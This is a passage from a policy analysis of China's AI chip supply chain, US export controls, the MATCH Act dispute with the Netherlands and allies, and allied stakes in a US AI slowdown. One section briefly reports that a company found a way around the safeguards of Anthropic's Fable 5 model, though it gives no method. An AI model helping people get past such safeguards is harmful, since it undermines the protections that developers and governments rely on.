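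The 240,000 figure looks doubtful. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the chips performed more like the previous generation. A smaller firm, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but no production has been confirmed.

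The disagreement has a modest effect on the 2026 total. Each Ascend 950 equals about half an H100, so removing all 240,000 would cut Huawei's output by about 0.12 million H100 equivalents, lowering it from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's. Foreign memory matters more, because the processors that use Korean or smuggled HBM provide about 0.38 million H100 equivalents, more than two-fifths of the total. Epoch AI expects the Korean stockpile to run out in 2026.

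Huawei's output in 2027 therefore depends heavily on CXMT. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even on that schedule, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. Nvidia's lead in usable memory would shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but its lead in processing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times.

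Huawei would reach about 11% in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

CXMT can afford to expand. A worldwide memory shortage has raised prices, and the company earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same months of 2025. Its planned factories could take it from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000, and its reported stockpile of immersion machines would help equip them.

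### Etching, deposition and stacking tools

Foreign companies still make about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment that China buys, according to Rhodium Group, but their share is shrinking. From July 2024 to March 2026, the five largest Chinese toolmakers increased their sales by an average of 36% a year, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by 3% a year. Naura, which makes almost every kind of tool except lithography machines, passed Tokyo Electron and KLA at the end of 2025 to become the third-largest supplier of non-lithography tools in China.

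If the whole market followed those two growth rates, Chinese firms would match foreign sales after about three and a quarter years, in mid-2029. That is probably too early for the tools that are hardest to make, because growth usually slows as companies get larger and the figures combine tools for simple and advanced chips.

Chinese factories can still buy some important foreign tools freely. Stacking memory or processors requires deep holes through the silicon to carry signals between layers. Epoch AI lists Lam Research's machines for etching these holes as controlled and Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled, so Chinese buyers could replace Lam's machines with Tokyo Electron's. Machines that bond dies together without solder face no export controls. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading supplier of one type. Besi made about 27% of its sales in China between January and June 2025, and 45% between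 October and December.

Huawei plans to use such machines to get around SMIC's limits. Its technique, LogicFolding, stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei says a partly stacked phone chip gained 54% in density in 2026, but it does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Size is again the problem, because with the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of two-layer chips at 800 square millimetres.

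### Chinese lithography machines

Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that Chinese companies have begun producing their own immersion DUV machines, but expects only limited commercial use at first. Earlier announcements give some reason for caution. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls a similar Chinese claim from a few years ago and has yet to hear of that machine in mass production.

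The Chinese EUV programme is more secret. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. According to TrendForce's summary of the report (2025), the machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, engineers had salvaged parts from older ASML machines, and their hardest problem was copying the very precise mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

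Private companies are working on the light source. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed one that it says produces more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Langdao's output was probably measured where the light forms, before the mirrors absorb much of it, which would make the real gap wider (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Langdao expects to start selling its source in three to five years. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a source that its founder says can already help inspect chips and develop photoresist (*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026)).

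ASML's demonstration machines used light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and it reached 250 watts about eleven years later. A Chinese firm starting from a similar level in 2026 would reach 250 watts around 2037 at ASML's pace, or around 2032 at twice that pace. China can learn from ASML's solutions and from its former engineers, but ASML could buy parts openly from the world's best suppliers. The Korean experts whom Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. They suspect that the announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

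### Did the controls delay China or speed it up?

Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's weakness to export controls, which limit how many chips it can make by restricting access to HBM and lithography equipment, and how good each chip is by leaving it reliant on SMIC's older process. Huawei's history is the best evidence for this. Until September 2020 it could order chips from TSMC's newest production lines. Six years later, its latest AI chip has half the processing power of an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

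ASML argues the opposite. In October 2026 its finance chief said that the MATCH Act, the American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking machines, would push China to make its own machines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has an interest in this argument because it would lose sales under the bill, but the argument could still be right.

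After the sanctions of 2019 and 2020, Huawei began using Chinese parts it had kept for emergencies in its products and became SMIC's largest customer for 7-nanometre chips. Huawei's steady orders gave SMIC the practice it needed to improve, as Báo Mới's *Huawei xây dựng 'Nvidia của riêng Trung Quốc'* (2026) explains. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, now says that Chinese processors are weaker than imported ones but that customers can count on getting them.

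Both accounts can be true. Suppose that without controls China would have had 100 units of AI computing power, 20 of them from Chinese chips, and that with controls it has 60 units, 40 of them from Chinese chips. The controls would have cut its computing power by 40% and doubled its chip industry's output.

Estimating the effect of the October 2022 controls requires knowing what Beijing was already doing. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that technological self-reliance was already a priority in the Five-Year Plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025. The national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion. The extra 44 billion yuan, around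 15%, is a crude upper guess at what the controls added to this one fund.

Even this baseline does not predate American pressure, because the 2019 round came a year after the ZTE ban and a few months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The EUV programme has the same problem. Ground News' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* summarises the Reuters report as describing a six-year push, which would put its start in about 2019, before the 2022 controls but after Washington had begun pressing the Dutch to stop EUV sales.

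A better test would compare controlled tools with uncontrolled ones. Chinese toolmakers should gain fastest where foreign firms can't sell if the controls drive Chinese self-supply, and at similar speeds everywhere if state policy drives it. Rhodium Group's growth figures combine the categories, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Chinese firms will try to make their own tools whether or not a ban exists, though a ban would bring them customers much sooner. Bonding machines are a small example. They are not under export controls, and Chinese buyers have bought many more from Besi, which suggests that they prefer foreign tools when they can get them. Naura still unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. It may have been preparing for a future ban, in which case its machine would be partly an effect of the controls.

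If export controls alone protected Huawei, Chinese companies should have returned to Nvidia when Washington reopened sales. Their purchases can't show whether this is true, because Beijing discouraged them from buying the H20 and delayed purchases of the H200. According to ServerNews, Beijing had increased its support for domestic chips after the American ban on the H20, so the ban seems to have strengthened a policy that outlasted it.

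Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied open-source AI projects to work on them much more often than before around major American policy announcements. The weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The study shows a correlation, and it covers software development rather than chip factories.

On this evidence, the controls have so far deprived China of more computing power than they have helped it to produce, since all its chipmakers together make about a twentieth of what Nvidia does. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese HBM and chipmaking machines become good enough for large-scale production.

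### How long each chokepoint could last

The table gives estimates of when Chinese suppliers could meet most of China's demand for each item at a quality good enough for AI chips. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence above, and their ranges are wide because most of the Chinese figures are plans, samples or leaks.

| Chokepoint | Places | Chinese supply in late 2026 | Likely end | Plausible range |
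|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | South Korea, US | Samples and limited production | About 2030 | 2028–2033 |
| Etching and deposition tools | Japan, US | Local firms hold about a quarter of the whole equipment market | About 2030 | 2028–2034 |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | First machines, limited use | About 2031 | 2029–2036 |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Prototype with no working chips | Mid-2030s | 2032 to after 2040 |
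| Manufacturing at TSMC's level | Taiwan | 7-nanometre class, about half the density | Late 2030s | 2033 to after 2040 |

The HBM date follows from Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. If each Ascend then equals about four H100s, as the scenario's assumptions imply, China would have enough domestic memory for roughly 3 to 4.5 million processors a year, within the range that Rhodium Group thinks Chinese factories could already print in 2027. The date for Taiwan is the latest because matching TSMC would take EUV machines and then several years of learning to use them, by which time TSMC will have advanced further.

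Servicing could remain a chokepoint even after Chinese firms start selling comparable machines, because SMIC and CXMT run production lines full of foreign tools. Those tools will need foreign parts until the factories replace them.

Of the five dates, the HBM date could change most suddenly, because Huawei might find a way to do without HBM. Half of its 2026 processors already seem to use ordinary memory. Chinese companies are also working on bonding memory directly onto the processor, and they can still freely buy the machines for this from Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria.

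## April to December 2026: the MATCH Act and the Dutch refusal

Chinese chip factories will probably need foreign machines and parts into the 2030s, and Dutch and Japanese companies may still supply many of them. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allied governments a deadline to stop these sales. If they missed it, American officials would have to impose the restrictions themselves. On 3 December 2026 the last obstacle to adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill was reportedly removed, while the Dutch government was still trying to block the act.

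### Machines, factories and repairs

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April. The bill would keep certain machines out of China altogether and cut certain factories off from almost anything with a link to American technology.

The banned machines include every immersion DUV model, "regardless of overlay". Overlay measures how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next, and existing rules use it to separate newer immersion machines from older ones. The bill also names tools that etch or fill deep holes through silicon, tools that etch at very low temperatures, and tools that deposit cobalt. The ban would also cover anything else that already needed an American licence for China.

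A covered factory is a Chinese-owned one that makes advanced chips, or any factory tied to SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. A Dutch company could sell an ordinary cleaning machine containing one controlled American part to an independent maker of car chips, but not to CXMT. The bill also counts Chinese toolmakers as covered factories, so Naura would lose foreign parts for its machines.

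The definition of servicing covers repairs, calibration, software updates and training, whether in person or remote, and even passing on good maintenance practice. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who advised SMIC by telephone would need a licence, and the original bill required officials to refuse it.

Factories that foreign companies already own in China are exempt while they remain foreign-owned. This protects the existing factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, but not new ones.

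### What happens when the deadline passes

American officials would begin negotiating with allies as soon as the bill became law. After 150 days they would have to certify that every allied country with relevant toolmakers had adopted matching controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching the American rules.

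The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened these terms in April with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) stayed closer to Baumgartner's original bill.

| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
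|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales to covered factories | Refuse licences | Refuse licences | Presume refusal |
| Servicing in covered factories | Licence needed, policy of refusal | Licence needed, policy of refusal | Licence needed |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

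A presumption of refusal leaves officials room to approve unusual cases. The committee also replaced the named types of machine with entries from the US control list and removed "materials" from the countrywide ban. That category could have included some Japanese photoresists.

Even 240 days would be faster than the first Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, which took 329. If the president signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 17 August. China could keep buying in the meantime, so the bill would require officials to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could extend the deadline.

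For an ally on the list, the Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to its companies' exports and servicing. The committee text gives the department several ways to do this:

- It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).
- It could withdraw the exemption that Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries received in December 2024.
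- It could forbid the use of American components in machines bound for China.
- It could apply an existing rule against dealing in goods whose export broke American law, which would make servicing those goods an offence.

The department would also write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain the new controls and the penalties for breaking them.

An ally could avoid the American controls by adopting its own. If it later weakened them, including by approving licences too easily, the United States would have 60 days to reimpose the American ones. The Senate text describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable route, but none of the three versions specifies any incentive, such as lower tariffs.

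The administration would decide whether an ally's rules had "the same practical effect" as American ones, so a president who wanted to avoid a quarrel could accept fairly modest Dutch changes. The Senate version would also require officials to certify, before acting against an ally, that further delay would materially harm national security. Both House versions expire after five years, and the committee text would let officials approve individual licences. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* therefore goes too far in calling the controls "almost immutable" on the grounds that a future president could not remove them alone.

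### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker of science legislation, lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors. The Senate version's sponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

Bills like this rarely pass on their own, so the sponsors tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. In June a U.S. House of Representatives amendment (2026) from Baumgartner contained the MATCH text, apparently for this purpose. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called for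 the final defence bill to include the MATCH Act.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the plan for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Unnamed people told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. They said that Congress had made few changes to the bill but had softened the ban on servicing restricted tools, so companies could service them with American permission. The softer rule resembles the House committee's text.

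In early December the MATCH Act was not yet law. Congress had not yet published the final defence bill, so it was unclear whether allies would get 150 or 240 days. Negotiators can still remove a measure at this stage, when the White House usually asks for final changes. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

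Congress is considering two other measures alongside the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to be trackable.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government opposed the bill from the start. In May it argued that the bill would harm ASML and strain relations with China, and said it preferred to judge each export licence separately, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). It lobbied against the bill in June. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma later took their objections to Washington.

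In mid-November the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the statement from Politico, and a complaint from the Dutch politician Bart Groothuis that Washington wanted to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China.

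The complaint is partly justified. Washington had approved sales of the H200, although Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China by November. The AI Overwatch Act would address part of the complaint by writing a ban on stronger chips into law, but the ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell.

On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch aim was to make sure the bill would "not be passed", as Zhang (2026) reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The Dutch and Chinese governments also agreed to keep discussing export controls. The setting was awkward, because an American senator who doubts that the Dutch share his concerns about China would see a Dutch minister criticising the bill in Beijing as fresh evidence.

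A day later the Dutch news site NL Times quoted a minister refusing to take instructions from Washington and saying the government was drawing a line here. The German investor page *ASML Aktie* (2026) repeats the remarks and reports that Dutch members of parliament asked the US Congress on 3 December to reject the bill.

Sjoerdsma had sought help from France, Germany and the European Commission. The Russian technology site CNews, citing Reuters, reported that he would press Washington not to apply the law if it passed, and that the Netherlands and the EU would consider countermeasures.

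EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report. Several ministers raised their concerns with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's most important suppliers are German: Zeiss, which makes its mirrors and lenses, and Trumpf, which makes lasers for its EUV light sources. Zeiss warned that the American measures would fall disproportionately on European companies.

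The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also claimed that Europe's existing controls had no leakage. That may be true if he meant that European companies obey European rules, but those rules let ASML service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The American bill's sponsors object to the rules as well as to any breaches.

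Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Congress may vote at about the same time.

### Europe's Blocking Statute

The EU's Blocking Statute protects European companies from foreign laws applied outside the foreign country's territory. The EU adopted it in November 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran. Once the EU adds a foreign law to the statute's list, European companies may not comply with that law unless the Commission permits them to, and they can sue for losses the law causes them.

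If the EU listed the MATCH Act, ASML could face American penalties for selling a machine to SMIC and Dutch penalties for refusing because of the American rule. ASML might then ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American law, arguing that defying it would seriously harm the company. It could also give a commercial reason for refusing Chinese orders, which regulators would struggle to disprove.

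The precedent is discouraging for Europe. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to its list of foreign laws that European companies must not obey. The French oil company Total still abandoned a large gas project in Iran, and many other companies with American business left too. They judged that losing access to the American financial system would cost more than any penalty a European court could impose.

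ASML would be giving up a much larger market in China than most of those companies had in Iran, so it has more reason to resist. But it depends on American suppliers for parts of its machines, which a European law cannot replace. The statute would mainly strengthen the Dutch position in negotiations, by making the American law diplomatically harder to enforce.

The EU also has a newer law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, that lets it respond with tariffs and restrictions on trade in services. French President Emmanuel Macron called the American approach coercion, according to UA.News, a Ukrainian site summarising a German television report. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was already preparing for the bill to pass. Retaliation would be difficult for governments that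 want American help against Russia, although worry about Russia also makes some of them less willing to follow Washington on China.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China

Japan would face the same deadline. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon with ASML as main targets of the bill, and Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service its tools in advanced Chinese factories. Japan is less able than the Netherlands to refuse, because it relies on American forces for its defence, has no equivalent of the EU to negotiate on its behalf, and is already in a dispute with China over Taiwan. But that dispute gives Tokyo a reason not to announce further restrictions on Chinese companies itself.

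The bill would apply to South Korea if American officials found that its companies made the covered machines. They probably would, since South Korean toolmakers such as SEMES sell etching and deposition tools. Korean memory makers could gain more than Korean toolmakers would lose, because the memory makers' factories in China are exempt, while their Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC would struggle to expand. TSMC would benefit in the same way from restrictions on SMIC.

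Exempting the foreign-owned factories removes one reason for South Korea and Taiwan to join the Dutch campaign, but these incentives don't show how any of the three governments would vote in a negotiation or respond to an American order.

China denounced the effort to attach chip controls to the defence bill in July, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). CNews reported that Beijing had also warned of possible countermeasures. But the Dutch minister quoted by NL Times said that after his own conversations he saw no sign China would retaliate against the Netherlands, because it regarded the bill as an American matter.

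If that is how Beijing sees it, the Netherlands might suffer less from a control imposed by Washington than from one the Dutch adopted themselves. The Nexperia dispute offers some support for this, since China retaliated against a Dutch decision there but left the Netherlands alone when the United States claimed jurisdiction over some of ASML's machines in 2023. The Dutch government therefore has a reason to object publicly and then let its companies comply, which would be hard to distinguish from a genuine refusal until the deadline.

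### ASML's sales in China

Press reports differ on how much of ASML's 2025 revenue came from China. IO+ gives 33% of €32.7 billion, while the market-data site MarketScreener gives 29.1%. Most likely, one figure covers only machines and the other also includes servicing. ASML's quarterly results give each country's share of machine sales, and machines brought in about three quarters of its revenue.

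The figures are consistent on that assumption. Machines would have brought in about €24.5 billion, and China's 33% share of that would be €8.1 billion. China's 29.1% share of total revenue would be €9.5 billion. The €1.4 billion difference would be Chinese spending on servicing and upgrades, or about 4% of ASML's total revenue.

ASML expects China's share of its total revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban would cut total revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. The lost revenue would equal nearly three quarters of ASML's expected Chinese revenue in 2026. Servicing in China seems to bring in only 4% of total revenue, so the estimate must include lost machine sales, since few factories would buy a machine that ASML could not install or repair.

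The softer version in the defence bill would cost less if American officials approved some licences, but could cost nearly as much if they refused most of them. ASML's shares had risen about 35% over the year by early December, which suggests investors expected demand from other chipmakers to make up for much of the loss.

### How Washington could force ASML to comply

The Commerce Department could control ASML's sales with little new legal theory. The December 2024 rule could already cover almost any foreign machine, and ASML and Tokyo Electron avoid it only because their countries are exempt. Without the exemption, ASML would have to apply for American licences, and its chief executive could not claim ignorance after receiving the department's letter.

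ASML would very probably comply. The United States accounted for 12.5% of its revenue, according to MarketScreener, and ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. It also obeyed the October 2022 rule on US persons within days, without waiting for the Dutch government.

If ASML kept selling anyway, Washington could restrict its supply of parts. Stopping all deliveries from Cymer, ASML's San Diego subsidiary, would also hurt American chipmakers. The MATCH Act points to a narrower method, letting Cymer supply light sources for machines going to TSMC but not to SMIC. This threat is much more credible because American chip supplies would continue.

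ASML could try to avoid the restriction by buying DUV light sources from Gigaphoton of Japan, but it would have to redesign and test its machines, and the new light source would probably contain chips that also brought it under American law. Tokyo Electron has a similar problem. It could replace many American parts with Japanese ones, but almost every advanced foundry that could make its controller chips uses American tools.

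Over a longer period, companies do find ways around such rules. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues against adding chip controls to the defence bill. He recalls that after Congress tightened controls on satellites in 1998, foreign makers designed satellites without American parts. A European manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, sold such satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, and Congress loosened the controls in 2012 after American companies had lost business.

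The satellite case is a reasonable warning about a control that lasts for decades. It is a weaker guide to the next five years, because ASML would have to replace an EUV light source that its own engineers and Cymer took many years to develop. A European programme to remove American technology from chipmaking machines might start because of the MATCH Act and still be unfinished when the House version expired.

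Servicing would be harder to control than sales, because an immersion machine is large and must pass through customs, while a repair may need only an engineer, a laptop and a spare part already in China. If the Dutch government agreed to the rule, it would check compliance itself and could refuse licences for parts and software. If the US imposed the rule without Dutch agreement, American investigators would have to find breaches themselves, relying heavily on ASML's own records and on Dutch officials, who could decline to help.

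The United States could also end the exemption from its US persons rule for American citizens who work for ASML in China. That would quickly remove some experienced engineers, but Dutch and Chinese engineers could take over much of the work.

### Whether compulsion can replace consent

Supporters of the bill say that the US has spent long enough trying to persuade its allies. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tougher policy towards China, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. ChinaTalk's clearest example of the gap is servicing, where American toolmakers face a restriction that ASML and Tokyo Electron do not.

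This part of the supporters' case is strong, because American requests to restrict servicing have so far failed. Their case is weaker if they expect the deadline to produce agreement, because the Dutch have become more publicly opposed as the MATCH Act has come closer to becoming law.

US opponents of the MATCH Act argue that the president already has the powers he needs. The newsletter Amuse on X, in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, points out that existing law directs him to seek allied controls "to the extent possible", which lets him accept a partial concession in exchange for something else. It argues that the Act would weaken his negotiating position by revealing to an ally in advance what Congress would accept.

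The newsletter supports its case for flexibility by citing the Dutch decision of September 2024 to control ASML's older immersion machines. Supporters of the MATCH Act could use the same example, because the Dutch moved after Washington had imposed a control and offered to withdraw it if they matched it. The Act would make that method compulsory.

The Dutch gave up little by agreeing in that case, because few machines were involved and the American rule applied only to advanced factories. The MATCH Act would cover all immersion machines across China and the repair of machines already there. The stakes were also high in the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, when European defiance made the United States give in.

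ASML is more exposed to American pressure than the pipeline companies were, and like TSMC in 2020, it needs American technology. But the Dutch government is behaving more like the European governments of 1982. American orders would probably stop most new machine sales, even over Dutch objections, but would control servicing only partly.

Overriding the Dutch on immersion machines would also make later negotiations harder for Washington. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that the bill needs allies who see the same security threat, while Europe's main worry is Russia. Washington would still need the Dutch to refuse licences for EUV machines, watch for smuggled parts and agree to the next control. American law could cover some of this, but Dutch officials would have less reason to volunteer information about a sale that only Washington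 wanted to stop.

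## What the four countries would gain and lose in a US slowdown

In deciding whether to tighten controls at America's request, an allied government would consider how the slowdown would affect its own country. The main benefit would be a lower risk that someone builds dangerous AI in a hurry. The Netherlands and Japan would benefit whether or not they helped, while the costs would fall on a few companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

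### Orders for chips, memory and machines

How far American chip orders fell would depend on what Washington restricted. If it stopped companies from training stronger models but let them keep selling existing ones, they would still need chips to serve customers, and safety researchers would need chips too. If it shut down data centres, orders would collapse.

Chips are scarce, so waiting customers would take up the first cancelled orders. In an invented example, factories can supply 100 units a year and buyers want 125, of which American AI companies want 80. American orders would have to fall by more than 25 units, almost a third, before any production line stood idle. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre process through 2028, so a six-month slowdown might barely affect the company. A slowdown with no announced end could do more damage, because investors might cancel data centres planned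 for running models.

Chinese companies could not use TSMC's spare capacity for AI chips, because American rules forbid TSMC to make such chips for them. They could order more phone and car chips, but these would add little to China's AI computing power.

Spare memory capacity would help China more. SK Hynix and Samsung cannot legally sell China separate stacks of any HBM newer than HBM2, so they would probably switch idle lines to ordinary DRAM. HBM uses far more wafers per gigabyte, so a small cut in its output would free capacity for a lot of ordinary memory. Huawei cannot legally buy that memory, but other Chinese companies can, and their purchases would leave more of CXMT's output for Huawei's cheaper processors. The extra supply would also lower prices and reduce the profits that CXMT is spending on new factories, so the net effect is uncertain.

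The companies that make chipmaking machines are most at risk. A chipmaker with idle lines stops buying machines, and ASML has no AI companies waiting to buy them instead. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed purchases in 2023, ASML sold the machines to China.

The Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China has cost little because ASML had other buyers, but ASML could lose those buyers in a long slowdown. If ASML earned 20 of every 100 euros in China and its other sales fell by a quarter, giving up China would cost it a quarter of its revenue instead of a fifth. ASML would press the Dutch government harder to allow sales to China just as Washington was asking for fewer.

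### Access to American models

Allies also buy AI from the United States, and in June 2026 they briefly lost access to some of it. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is closely related to Mythos but has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the extension of export controls to AI models as unprecedented.

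According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after a company that CNN identified as Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The government's letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

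The department allowed some use of Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Fable returned to the public, but according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites the trade publication BankInfoSecurity, only vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to the practice as a long-term default.

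The June letter made no exception for allies, whereas the chipmaking rule of December 2024 had exempted 33 countries. Under the letter, a Dutch ministry needed the same permission as a Chinese company. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence because these models find security flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They concede that basic failings, such as unpatched systems, still explain most successful attacks, so the danger to allies is mainly in the future.

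The June episode was an 18-day dispute over security in which Americans also lost access to the models, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat allies in a planned slowdown. In a slowdown, the government would have a stronger motive to restrict foreign users, because Chinese companies distil American models through fraudulent accounts and restricting foreign accounts would be one way to stop them. That restriction would also shut out Japanese and Dutch customers unless Washington exempted them.

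Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders and keep open-weight models in reserve. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though, so an ally that relied on them would have one more reason to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act began in May, so the June letter cannot have caused it, but the letter gave the Netherlands another example of an American rule that took no account of allies.

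### Who decides when the slowdown ends

In Plan B the American president would decide when companies could resume frontier work, so an ally that tightened its controls would not know how long it was committing to them. If work resumed after four months, the ally would have angered China for a very short delay. If the slowdown lasted three years, its companies would lose three years of Chinese sales.

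An ally might also want a longer slowdown than Washington does. A Dutch government worried about accidents could give up sales to gain time for safety work, then have no formal means of objecting if the United States used its lead to build stronger military systems.

Existing bodies give the four places little influence over this decision. Belfield lists Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, as members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as of 2024. The Netherlands takes part only through the EU's AI Office. The network's members compare methods for testing models but do not decide how fast companies may develop them.

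### How many governments each control needs

Controls differ in how many governments must take part. For each control, the table gives the number of governments, including the United States, whose companies are main suppliers outside China. HBM has three main makers but needs two governments, because two of the makers are from the same country.

| Item | Places with a main supplier | Governments | Does US law already cover the foreign suppliers? |
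|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 1 | No, exempt |
| Coating and developing machines | Japan | 1 | No, exempt |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | 2 | No, both exempt |
| HBM | South Korea, US | 2 | Yes |
| AI chip manufacture | Taiwan, South Korea, US | 3 | Yes |
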